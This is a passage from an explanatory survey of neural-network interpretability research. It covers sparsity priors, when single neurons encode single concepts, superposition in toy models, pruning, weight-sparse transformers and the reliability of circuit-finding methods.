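| Chance of each possible link | One-to-one score without limit | One-to-one score with limit | Links wrong with limit |
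|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 21% |

Limiting the links did not help at 90%. Scores were also low at 10%, even though the model recovered the graph almost perfectly. With ten actions and a 10% chance of each link, about 35% of the variables have no action that moves them, so the actions give no information about them. Separation therefore depends on different actions moving different combinations of variables, not just on having few links.

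In the tests of influences over time, every variable affected its own next value, so each had at least one link. The limit raised the score from 0.66 to 1.0 when each link between different variables had a 10% chance of existing, but only from 0.61 to 0.82 when the chance was 40%. The model also made more mistakes in the denser graphs, so the difficulty of learning the graph may explain part of the decline.

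One reply to the objection is to restrict the theory to knowledge that people can put into words. Densely linked variables may exist, but people would not have named them. This is hard to accept without exceptions, because people have words for many things that have many direct causes, such as a price or a mood.

Lachapelle and colleagues suggest another reply, that objects may interact only in particular situations. They call this "contextual sparsity." On a billiard table with 15 balls, any ball can hit any other, so a graph of all possible influences, including each ball's influence on itself, has all 225 links. But at most moments, hardly any balls are touching. The existing theorems use one graph for all moments, so they cannot exploit this sparsity. Lachapelle and colleagues believe their tools could cover such cases but leave the proof to future work.

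## When does one neuron in a small network hold one concept?

Mechanism sparsity relies on information about how concepts influence one another. Many ordinary networks lack this information, yet some of their neurons still respond to a single concept. Researchers study when this happens in small networks, where they can list every concept in the data and compare it with every neuron. If a network has more neurons than concepts, two common constraints are often enough to make individual neurons respond to single concepts. Activity cannot fall below zero, and training penalises large activities and weights. If the network has fewer neurons than concepts, sparse data tend to make individual neurons respond to several concepts.

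### How a floor at zero separates factors

A penalty on squared activity alone does not favor a code over a rotated version of it. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that the penalty can favor one over the other if activity cannot be negative. Biological neurons meet this condition because their firing rates cannot be negative, and so do artificial neurons that replace negative sums with zero.

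Suppose two factors, s₁ and s₂, each have a mean of zero and range from −1 to 1. A neuron that encodes s₁ alone needs an offset of 1 to keep its activity from going negative, so its activity is s₁ + 1. Its energy, meaning its average squared activity, is the variance of s₁ plus the square of the offset. Rotating the code leaves the total variance unchanged, so any change in total energy comes from the offsets.

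If the factors are independent, every combination of values can occur and the data fill a square. After a 45-degree turn, one neuron follows (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and the other follows (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Both have a minimum of −√2, which the first reaches when both factors are −1 and the second reaches when s₁ is −1 and s₂ is 1. Each neuron therefore needs an offset of √2, and the squared offsets total 4 instead of 2.

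The outcome changes if the data fill only the diamond |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1. Each factor still reaches −1, but only when the other is zero, so neither rotated sum falls below −1/√2.

| Where the data lie | Squared offsets with one factor per neuron | Squared offsets after a 45° turn |
|---|---|---|
| The whole square | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| The diamond only | 1 + 1 = 2 | ½ + ½ = 1 |

For the square, the total at an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees is 2(1 + sin 2θ), which increases with θ. A network that starts below 45 degrees and lowers its energy in small steps will therefore end on the true axes. In the earlier two-source example, training with the L1 penalty could stop at the mixtures instead.

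The first theorem of Whittington and colleagues covers any number of neurons and factors. It assumes that the factors are independent and have the same variance and the same range, from −a to a. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus an offset. The total variance is fixed, so the network cannot save energy just by shrinking its activity. The lowest possible energy for a given set of weights is then

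a fixed amount + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|,

where Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k in neuron j, and the sum covers every neuron and every pair of different factors. The second term is zero only if no neuron combines two factors. Several neurons may still follow the same factor.

In a second theorem, the network receives only linear mixtures of the factors and has to reconstruct them exactly. The result is the same if the mixing vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long, and if the total squared weight of the readout is fixed. The network can therefore separate factors it never observes directly.

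Both theorems apply only to linear codes. The original version of the second theorem omitted this condition, and Whittington and colleagues later published a correction with a counterexample. Let u and v be the two rotated sums. One neuron equals u when u is positive, a second equals −u when u is negative, and both are zero otherwise. Two more neurons do the same for v. No neuron needs an offset. If the factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, this mixed code has an energy of 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same total readout weight. Splitting s₁ and s₂ themselves into positive and negative parts gives the same energy as the mixed code, so minimising energy no longer determines the choice of axes. The evidence that nonlinear networks separate factors is therefore experimental.

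### Tests in networks, and why an L1 penalty failed

In one experiment, Whittington and colleagues mixed six independent factors and trained a linear network with 188 hidden neurons to predict weighted sums of them. They penalised negative activity, squared activity and squared weights. The neurons specialised in single factors when all three penalties were present, but still responded to mixtures of factors when any one was removed. The weight penalty keeps the network from simply shrinking its activity.

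Networks with five nonlinear hidden layers also separated the factors. But when the researchers cubed each input, only the later layers separated them, because the early layers had to undo the cubing and so could not be linear in the factors. The constraints also worked in autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their own input without labels. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes with six known factors, the constraints generally gave better separation than β-VAE, a standard method that pushes the hidden units towards independence.

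An L1 penalty on activity did not separate the six factors at any strength the researchers tried. The penalty is lower for mixtures than for the separate factors, as it was for the earlier sources that were rarely zero. For two factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the expected L1 norm of the code is 1.00 when each neuron holds one factor, and 0.94 when the code is rotated by 45 degrees so that each neuron holds a mixture.

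Requiring activity to be nonnegative reverses the preference. The L1 penalty on a nonnegative neuron is its average activity, which here equals its offset. The offsets total 2 on the true axes and 2.83 after the rotation, so the penalty is lower on the true axes. An L1 penalty that fails by itself can therefore succeed when activity can't be negative.

The L1 penalty also did well when Whittington and colleagues trained an autoencoder on six categories, only one of which was present at a time. The neurons separated the categories with either the L1 penalty or the original constraints. An object's category and position may therefore need different priors, because each category is usually absent while the object always has a position.

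### Range matters more than independence

Independent factors always fill the corners of the square, but correlated factors can fill them too. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which a separate neuron for each factor is best, for any finite dataset. The conditions apply to a linear autoencoder that reconstructs the factors perfectly with nonnegative activity, while keeping squared activity and squared weights low.

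When two factors are uncorrelated and each ranges from −1 to 1, one factor per neuron is best if a rubber band stretched around all the data points would enclose the circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The square meets this condition, but the diamond does not. If we cut the four corners off the square equally, separate neurons remain best until the cuts reach the circle, when about 17% of the square's area is gone.

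Correlation changes the circle into an ellipse. But if the data include all four corners, the band encloses the ellipse however strongly the factors are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues call such factors range independent, because the value of one does not restrict how high or low the other can go. This is a weaker requirement than statistical independence, where knowing the value of one factor does not change the probabilities of the other's values.

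A single data point can therefore determine whether each neuron holds one concept. In one test, removing one point from a corner changed the best code from one neuron per concept to neurons that mix concepts. This happens partly because the network had to reconstruct every point perfectly. When small errors were allowed, it ignored very rare points.

The theory covers linear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues tested its main prediction in nonlinear ones. In one task, an image contains a single bright pixel, and the network outputs which of nine regions the pixel is in and where in that region it lies. When all combinations of the two answers were equally common, different hidden neurons encoded each answer. Removing combinations at the corners made neurons mix the two answers much more than removing combinations along the diagonal did. It also caused more mixing than correlations that made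 the answers just as informative about each other but kept every corner occupied. An autoencoder and a model trained on realistic images showed the same pattern.

Recurrent networks, which pass activity from one time step to the next, gave similar results. Dorrell and colleagues trained them to produce two waves at once. When one wave had twice the frequency of the other, as with cos t and cos 2t, the networks mixed both waves in the same neurons. These two waves are never at −1 together, because cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is −1. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the waves came arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the networks represented each wave with separate neurons.

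The researchers then used the theory to explain two sets of brain recordings that seemed to conflict. Grid cells, found in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at places that form a hexagonal pattern. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the pattern but the cells still represented position alone. Boccara and colleagues found that the pattern warped towards the rewards, so the cells represented a mixture of position and reward.

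Whittington and colleagues suggested that position and reward were independent in Butler and co-workers' experiment but not in Boccara and co-workers'. Dorrell and colleagues point out that they were independent in neither, since the animals in Butler's experiment were also much more likely to find rewards in some places than in others. But Butler and co-workers sometimes scattered rewards at random, so every combination of position and reward remained possible. Boccara and co-workers kept the possible reward sites fixed for a day, which ruled out many combinations.

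To test this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to report their own position and their displacement from a reward in many simulated rooms. Neurons encoded the two variables separately even as the share of rooms with fixed reward sites grew, and mixed them only when every room had fixed sites. The simulations reproduce the difference between the experiments, but that difference was already known, so predicting the outcome of a new recording would be a stronger test.

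In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent, and each neuron followed one object. When the researchers analysed the neurons as if they knew of only two objects, the neurons for the third seemed to respond to both of the others. Some neurons that look polysemantic may therefore represent a single concept that researchers haven't tested for.

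### More features than dimensions

The networks so far had at least as many neurons as factors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks with too few. They generated lists of features, each of which is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses a list x into a shorter list h = Wx and tries to rebuild x as

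ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature. There is no sparsity penalty, so "sparse" here describes only the data.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p and is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network could keep the first feature and always guess the average of the second, which is p/2. The expected error is the variance of the second feature,

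p/3 − p²/4.

Or it could store both features in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, and rebuild them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, the result is exact. If both are active, say at 0.7 and 0.2, then h is 0.5 and the network rebuilds them as 0.5 and 0. Each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected error is

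2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3.

Sharing the dimension therefore gives the lower error when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.031 for keeping one feature and 0.003 for sharing. At p = 0.8, it is 0.107 for keeping one feature and 0.213 for sharing.

Sharing also helps less when the second feature is less important. If errors on that feature count only a tenth as much, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16, because it introduces errors in the first feature and the benefit from storing the second is now small. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance in trained networks, they found sharp boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, storing it in superposition and giving it the whole dimension.

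The nonlinear readout is essential. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar case in which each feature is either on or off. With ReLU, the unrecovered share of each feature's variance approaches zero as the features become rarer, while the best linear readout always misses half of the variance. Someone using a linear test could therefore conclude that a network has lost much of a feature that its next layer can recover almost perfectly.

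With more features, their directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. With dense data, the networks stored only the two most important features, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, they stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. Opposite directions work well because, when only one feature in the pair is active, it has a negative effect on the other's output, which ReLU sets to zero. Sparse data make these cases more common relative to those in which several features interfere at once.

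In these networks, h has no preferred axes, like the rotated codes discussed earlier. Shi and colleagues note that a rotation can make units polysemantic even if the features' directions do not overlap, so a polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition.

Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden layer preferred axes by applying ReLU to it as well. They trained networks with five hidden neurons on ten features of decreasing importance. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

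| Chance that a feature is active | Neurons with one feature | What the other neurons hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | – |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | Three features across two neurons |
| 15% | 2 | Five features across three neurons |
| 12% | 1 | Six features across four neurons |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | Eight features across five neurons |
| 4% or less | 0 | A pair of neurons for each feature |

As the data become sparser, the number of neurons with a single feature falls from five to none. The five neurons in the top row are readable, but they can hold only five of the ten features, so the network discards the other five.

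Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this experiment. Copying the features does not require ReLU in the hidden layer, so the trained network avoids ReLU's effects where possible. They also trained networks to compute each feature's absolute value, which does require ReLU, and report that networks can do this in superposition. They caution that it is unclear how far these results apply to larger networks.

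### Extra neurons do not guarantee readable ones

If a shortage of neurons causes mixing, adding neurons might prevent it. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested this with 512 features, each active one time in 64, so about eight were active at once. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, which put the input in superposition. A network with 1,024 hidden neurons, twice as many as there were features, had to recover the features.

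The features were activated one at a time, and a neuron counted as monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its total response came from one of them.

Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, produced many more monosemantic neurons without changing the final error. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. The architecture, the data and the final error were the same, so none of them determined whether the neurons were readable.

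The monosemantic neurons also had moderately negative biases, where a bias is the constant a neuron adds to its input. A moderately negative bias keeps the neuron at zero unless its input is fairly strong, which filters out the weak false signals from overlapping features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every network with biases of about −1. At first no neuron responded to anything and the network could not learn, so they gradually moved the biases toward zero until neurons began to respond. They made this adjustment only in the first half of training.

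With the negative starting bias, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their error was slightly lower than before. Penalising activity directly to make it sparse gave comparable performance. The starting bias is itself a prior, because it affects which of several equally good solutions training reaches.

Even the most readable networks still had about 64 polysemantic neurons, as many as there were input numbers, and these responded to most features. Jermyn and colleagues found that together these neurons computed a simple linear correction, which adjusted the network's confidence in its output. So part of the network's computation did not correspond to any single feature, although the researchers could still explain it.

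The method has other limits. Adding neurons requires more computation, and simple attempts to offset this by making the network sparse raised the error substantially. Mixing also increased when features became so common that more than 64 were active at once. On a second task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower errors, but producing them reliably required a higher learning rate or less shrinking of the weights during training, in addition to a negative starting bias.

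*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Lecomte and co-workers showed that a sparsity penalty or noise in the neurons can incidentally produce polysemantic neurons, even when there are enough dimensions. The earlier two-source example, which had a unit for each source, is a simple case of this.

Suppose two features never occur together, and a network has two units whose activity can be negative. The network could represent each feature with its own unit, or it could use positive values of one unit for the first feature and negative values for the second, leaving the other unit unused. With a ReLU readout, both codes reconstruct the features perfectly and have the same L1. Neither the error nor the penalty favours separate units, so the starting weights may determine which code the network learns. If the features do sometimes occur together, their contributions to the shared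 unit partly cancel. This lowers the L1 but introduces some error, so a strong penalty may favour sharing. Restricting activity to zero or above rules out this particular way of sharing a unit.

### When related concepts share directions

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes concepts that share dimensions only to save space from concepts whose sharing reflects how they are related. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" rarely occur in the same text, so a network can store them in overlapping directions without much confusion. The days of the week may instead share a set of dimensions because their order and cycle matter.

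Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlations between features affect how networks arrange them. Their networks tended to put features that occur together at right angles, which keeps them from interfering. When there was no room for that, the networks put them side by side or merged them into one direction that represented both. Features that never occur together tended to lie in opposite directions.

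*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap between correlated features can be useful. Suppose two words always appear together, and a network has one dimension for both. If each word has a weight of 1/√2, the network rebuilds each one from half of its own signal and half of the other's, which is exact when both words are present or both are absent. The squared weights total 1. Storing the words in opposite directions would raise that total to 2 and would fail whenever the words appeared together.

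The reduction in squared weights grows with the number of features. Storing d features at full strength and using ReLU to remove the interference takes squared weights that sum to about d. If the features vary together so closely that m dimensions capture all their variation, the sum is only m. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours directions that follow the correlations. But in the networks of Whittington and colleagues, which had more neurons than they needed and were trained on independent factors, the same kind of penalty helped to separate the factors.

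To test this on real correlations, Prieto and colleagues recorded which words occurred in passages of Wikipedia text, using the 10,000 most frequent words apart from common function words. They then trained the same kind of network that Elhage and colleagues used to compress and rebuild these lists. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters, such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers penalised large weights.

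In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. Seasonal words lay near the months they tend to occur with, so the presence of "December" helped the network rebuild "Christmas". A simple analysis of the word counts also revealed the circle, so the structure came from the data, as in the experiments on natural images. The shortage of dimensions and the weight penalty affected how much of this structure appeared in the network.

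In a simulation with twelve features whose correlations formed a ring, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and in networks with twelve dimensions each feature had its own direction.

These results make it less clear that a readable network must have one neuron per concept. A direction between "December", "January" and "Christmas" is polysemantic if the concepts are individual words, but a person could reasonably call it "winter". The toy models avoid this difficulty because their designers decide what counts as a feature.

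### Which kinds of sparsity help

When a network has too few neurons, sparse data make single neurons harder to read but let the network represent more concepts. In the one-dimensional example, the single unit is easy to describe at p = 0.8 because it represents only one of the two features. At p = 0.1, it represents both and rarely confuses them. Sparsity can also help an analyst find the features later in combinations of neurons, because dictionary learning can identify overlapping directions only if few of them are active at once.

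Activation sparsity is most useful when the network has enough neurons and each concept is usually absent. Under those conditions, it favours separate neurons for categories. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, it performed about as well as a negative starting bias. It is a poor choice for factors that are always present, such as position, unless activity also cannot go below zero. Even for rare concepts, it can fail to separate those that were mixed when training began.

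Experiments on these small networks offer little support for weight sparsity. In those of Whittington and colleagues, an L1 penalty on the weights did not separate the factors. Jermyn and colleagues tried simple ways to make their networks sparse, but these raised the error. Neither group explored weight sparsity in depth.

When a network had neurons to spare, the priors mostly changed how it arranged information it would have learned anyway. The mixed and monosemantic networks of Jermyn and colleagues recovered the features equally well, and the separate and rotated codes in the square example contain the same information. When neurons were scarce, the sparsity of the data also affected which concepts the network represented at all. How closely either case resembles a large language model depends partly on whether the model has too few neurons for its concepts, and nobody can count those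 concepts in advance.

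## Does removing most connections make a network's parts readable?

Penalising weights did little to separate concepts in toy networks, but pruning gave fully connected image classifiers local receptive fields. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether pruning also makes a large, accurate network easier to read. They thought pruning might help by removing connections that obscure a simpler computation, hurt by squeezing the network's concepts into less space, or make no difference.

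They applied the same method, iterative magnitude pruning, to ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Each round deleted 20% of the remaining weights. This removes connections but keeps every unit, so the pruned network could still have as many readable units as the original.

To count readable units, they used network dissection, which relies on images whose pixels people have labelled with colours, textures, objects and scenes. It marks the places where a unit is most active and compares them with the places that show a given concept. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the area that the two cover together, which is an easy threshold to pass. For example, if the unit marks 100 pixels, the concept covers 100 and they share 10, the overlap is 10 out of 190, or 5.3%, so the unit counts as interpretable.

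As three networks were pruned, the number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Pruning never increased the number of interpretable units, so by this measure, the extra connections had not been making units harder to interpret.

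Removing connections might simplify the computation that links units even if the units themselves stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, therefore examined circuits in a pruned vision transformer, an image classifier with the architecture that most language models use. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes (mostly single activations) that reproduces the model's decisions about that class when every other node stays at its average value. The circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average in the original model and 15.8% after Zhang removed either 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the model.

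The pruned circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. The remaining weights divided more cleanly into groups of strongly connected units, but the decisions became no simpler. Zhang suggests that pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised, whereas in a network that is sparse during training, the computation can form around the few connections available. Frankle and Bau's networks were retrained from an early stage, but a dense network had already determined which connections they could use.

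### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers to predict Python code and made the weights sparse during training. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called channels, which its layers read from and add to. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens, and layers of ordinary neurons process each token separately.

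Limiting each neuron to a few connections gives the network less room to spread a concept over many channels. Suppose a neuron reads a concept from one channel with a weight of 3. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, so the concept lies equally across two channels, the neuron needs two weights of 2.12 to give the same output. The squared weights add up to 9 in both cases, so a penalty on squared weights is the same for both codes, but the rotated one uses two connections instead of one. Each neuron that reads a concept spread over 100 channels would need 100 connections. A limit on connections can therefore favour one code over another that predicts equally well, and it discourages superposition.

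A limit on the number of connections doesn't always favour separate concepts. If every later neuron uses the sum of two concepts, storing that sum in one channel takes fewer connections than storing each concept separately. Counting links can likewise favour the sum and difference of two hidden variables over the variables themselves. Unlike a penalty on wire length, the limit also counts every connection equally, whichever units it joins.

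After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if its next update was large enough. They usually tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, as Sparling does with its map. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, keeping only the largest quarter or so of them in most places in the network.

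They then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=".

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers attached a switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value over the training data. An optimiser adjusted the switches, but not the model's weights, so that the model did the task with as few nodes as possible. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

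The circuits had about 16 times fewer edges (nonzero weights between nodes) than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers ablated a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, the model did much worse at the task. By the researchers' tests, these circuits were both sufficient and necessary. But Zhang's results are a reason for caution about the factor of 16, because a sparse model has fewer edges between any given set of nodes.

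### Circuits for quotation marks and brackets

The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first layer of neurons detects that a mark is present. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, which determines the tokens it copies from, and the second as its value, which is the information it copies.
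3. At the end of the string, the head looks back to the opening mark and copies its type, so the model predicts the matching mark.

People can name both properties, though the training data did not label either. Some nodes in the circuit, but not all, responded to a single concept across all the training data. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

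A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested, to decide whether one or two closing brackets should come next. Several channels detect opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over the preceding text, and another head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also made the full model treat a flat list as nested by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than a low loss on the task, because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

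However, the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In circuits for more complex tasks, the model often spread a concept over several nodes that also did other things.

### The cost, and the part played by sparse activations

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability, because computer chips multiply solid blocks of numbers efficiently but not blocks with zeros scattered through them. When a model's size was fixed, making it sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Using a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this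 as a challenge.

The experiment limited activations as well as weights, so it also doesn't isolate the effect of weight sparsity. When the researchers varied the limit on activations, some activation sparsity improved the balance between readability and performance, but too much made it worse. Sparser weights also made the values in the channels sparser, even though nothing limited those values directly.

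Activation sparsity can make neurons readable without sparse weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model with dense weights on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only eight could be active at a time. Another language model described the passages that activated a neuron most, then used the description to predict whether other passages would activate it. These predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 67% for a dense model of the same width, 61% for a dense model with the same loss, and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's confidence in its prediction, and the median was 12.

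Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a model with sparse weights but no limit on activations. On two of four tasks, ablating the circuits they found barely hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary. This might mean that weight sparsity is not enough without activation sparsity. But about 32% of the weights in the model's main layers were nonzero, far more than the 1 in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' models, so the result is weak evidence about models that sparse.

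### Does a small circuit describe the model?

A researcher repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment in 2026 with models trained on simple stories and also found smaller circuits in the sparse models. This replication measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of edges, so the earlier result was not just a consequence of counting edges. The sparse models' circuits were clearly smaller on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

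The replication also tested whether the method for finding circuits would find one for a rule the model had no reason to have learned. In the original task, the model reads the start of a sentence about a named person and has to continue with "he" or "she". In a nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit that followed this rule more than 95% of the time, though it used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

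This can happen because choosing which nodes to delete is a kind of training. If two nodes normally cancel each other out, deleting one of them produces behaviour the full model never showed. Transformers also rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer. Deleting nodes makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a small contribution can determine the answer.

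The search also changed what nodes meant. In the full model, one node was positive for men's names and close to zero otherwise, but in the circuit it was negative for women's names. Another node distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit. Labels for these nodes based on the circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

Some circuits also generalised differently from the model. In one task, a sentence mentions two people and the model must choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. The examples used in the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The search reached its target loss in 77 of 100 runs, and many of these produced circuits that used this shortcut. When both people had the same gender, those circuits were almost always wrong, whereas the full model was right 81% of the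 time.

These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which each deleted node can take any value it has in normal use. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that even faithfulness scores can rank a worse circuit above a better one. A task may also have more than one acceptable circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two different circuits both preserve nearly all of a model's performance on a task.

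Zhang changed the search to avoid two of these problems. Zhang required each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and prevented rescaling from amplifying the remaining nodes more than the full model would have. Without the limit on rescaling, pruned circuits could look smaller than they were.

To check the circuits, Zhang removed 70% of the model's weights without retraining, then restored some of them. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring the weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring the weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or random nodes undid at most 42%. A careful search can therefore find parts that a model depends on, but Zhang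 did not apply this search to models that were sparse during training.

### What single weights do

Examining the connections one at a time avoids the search. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one nonzero weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to a language model, which generated up to 100 short candidate rules for when the weight matters, each a computer function that selects certain tokens.

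To score a rule, they restored the weight only at the tokens it selects. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by D, and the loss is still d higher than normal after this partial repair, then

recovery = 1 − d/D.

They also restored the weight at all the other tokens, which should recover little. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, the recovery from the other tokens is at most 0.25, and it selects no more than half of all tokens. For one weight in the model of Gao and colleagues, the rule selected the tokens "import" and "from". Restoring the weight at those tokens recovered 100% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

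In their summary, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have such a description, depending on how strict the test is. The strictest version requires a rule's average score to be reliably high over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on new text | Passes the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
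| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models, which come from the replication, are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the share of readable weights is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. A single weight usually has a smaller effect in a dense model, so noise could hide what it does, but the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the shares by up to about 30 percentage points, but did not change the models' ranking.

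Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules cannot express, since rules depend only on nearby tokens and cannot capture, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. But a rule can pass without describing a concept. Many rules just list tokens, and a list such as "th", "ode" and "b" has no obvious name. The test also shows when a weight matters, but not what it contributes.

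A neuron's weights sometimes show distinctions that its activation doesn't. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, but which of its nine input weights matter depends on whether the number has one, two or three digits. "Number" is a fair description of the neuron, but it leaves out this distinction.

### Making a trained model sparse

Training sparse models from scratch takes too much compute for large models, so several groups have tried adding sparsity after training. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) left the weights dense and limited which earlier tokens each attention head could read from. It put a gate on every possible connection between two tokens, and the model computed which gates to open for each text. Further training minimised the number of open gates while keeping the loss close to its original value.

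| Model | Size | Loss before | Loss after | Attention connections in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million weights | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion weights | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

In a text of 64 tokens, 0.22% is fewer than ten connections per head. The rise in OLMo's loss means the model typically gives the right next token about 5% less probability than before. Most attention connections therefore seem unnecessary for predicting text, at least after retraining.

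The circuits also became smaller. When the task was to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, 61 attention heads were needed to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 9 in the sparse version. On other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The number of heads is the fairer comparison, because the method removes connections everywhere, as pruning does. Draye and colleagues mainly made it easier to see where information travels, but they still needed a separate tool to identify the features it carries. Their circuits also describe the retrained models, which may work differently from the originals.

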